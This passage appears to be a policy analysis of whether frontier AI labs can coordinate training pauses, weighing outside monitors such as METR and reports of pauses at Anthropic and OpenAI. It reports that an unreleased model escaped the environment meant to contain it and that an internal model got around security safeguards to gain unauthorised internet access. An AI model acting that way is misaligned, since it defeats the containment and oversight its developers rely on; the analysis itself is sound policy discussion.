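
An outside monitor might help, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that the industry can police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring of Anthropic and bank regulation, because METR doesn't have the serious government penalties that bank regulators can rely on. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the penalty for secret racing comes from the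 rival, who starts racing too. An evaluator without legal powers could therefore still be useful if it reported quickly and competitors believed it.

OpenAI responded the same day with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions no competitor that had delayed a training run in response. That is weak evidence that competitors refused to delay, because the report appeared within hours of the announcement and a competitor could slow down without saying so.

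OpenAI had already held back some training before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Lotz dates a delay to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. These may be two accounts of the same pause, so outsiders may struggle to date even a pause that the press covered.

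Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Such an agreement would set an expected time for everyone to stop, which firms in the middle zone of trust lack. Anthropic instead paused first, but only for a few weeks and with the option of resuming. It could have had good reasons to pause whatever its rivals did, since better security also protects its own model from theft. The pause therefore doesn't show how far Anthropic trusts its competitors to follow.
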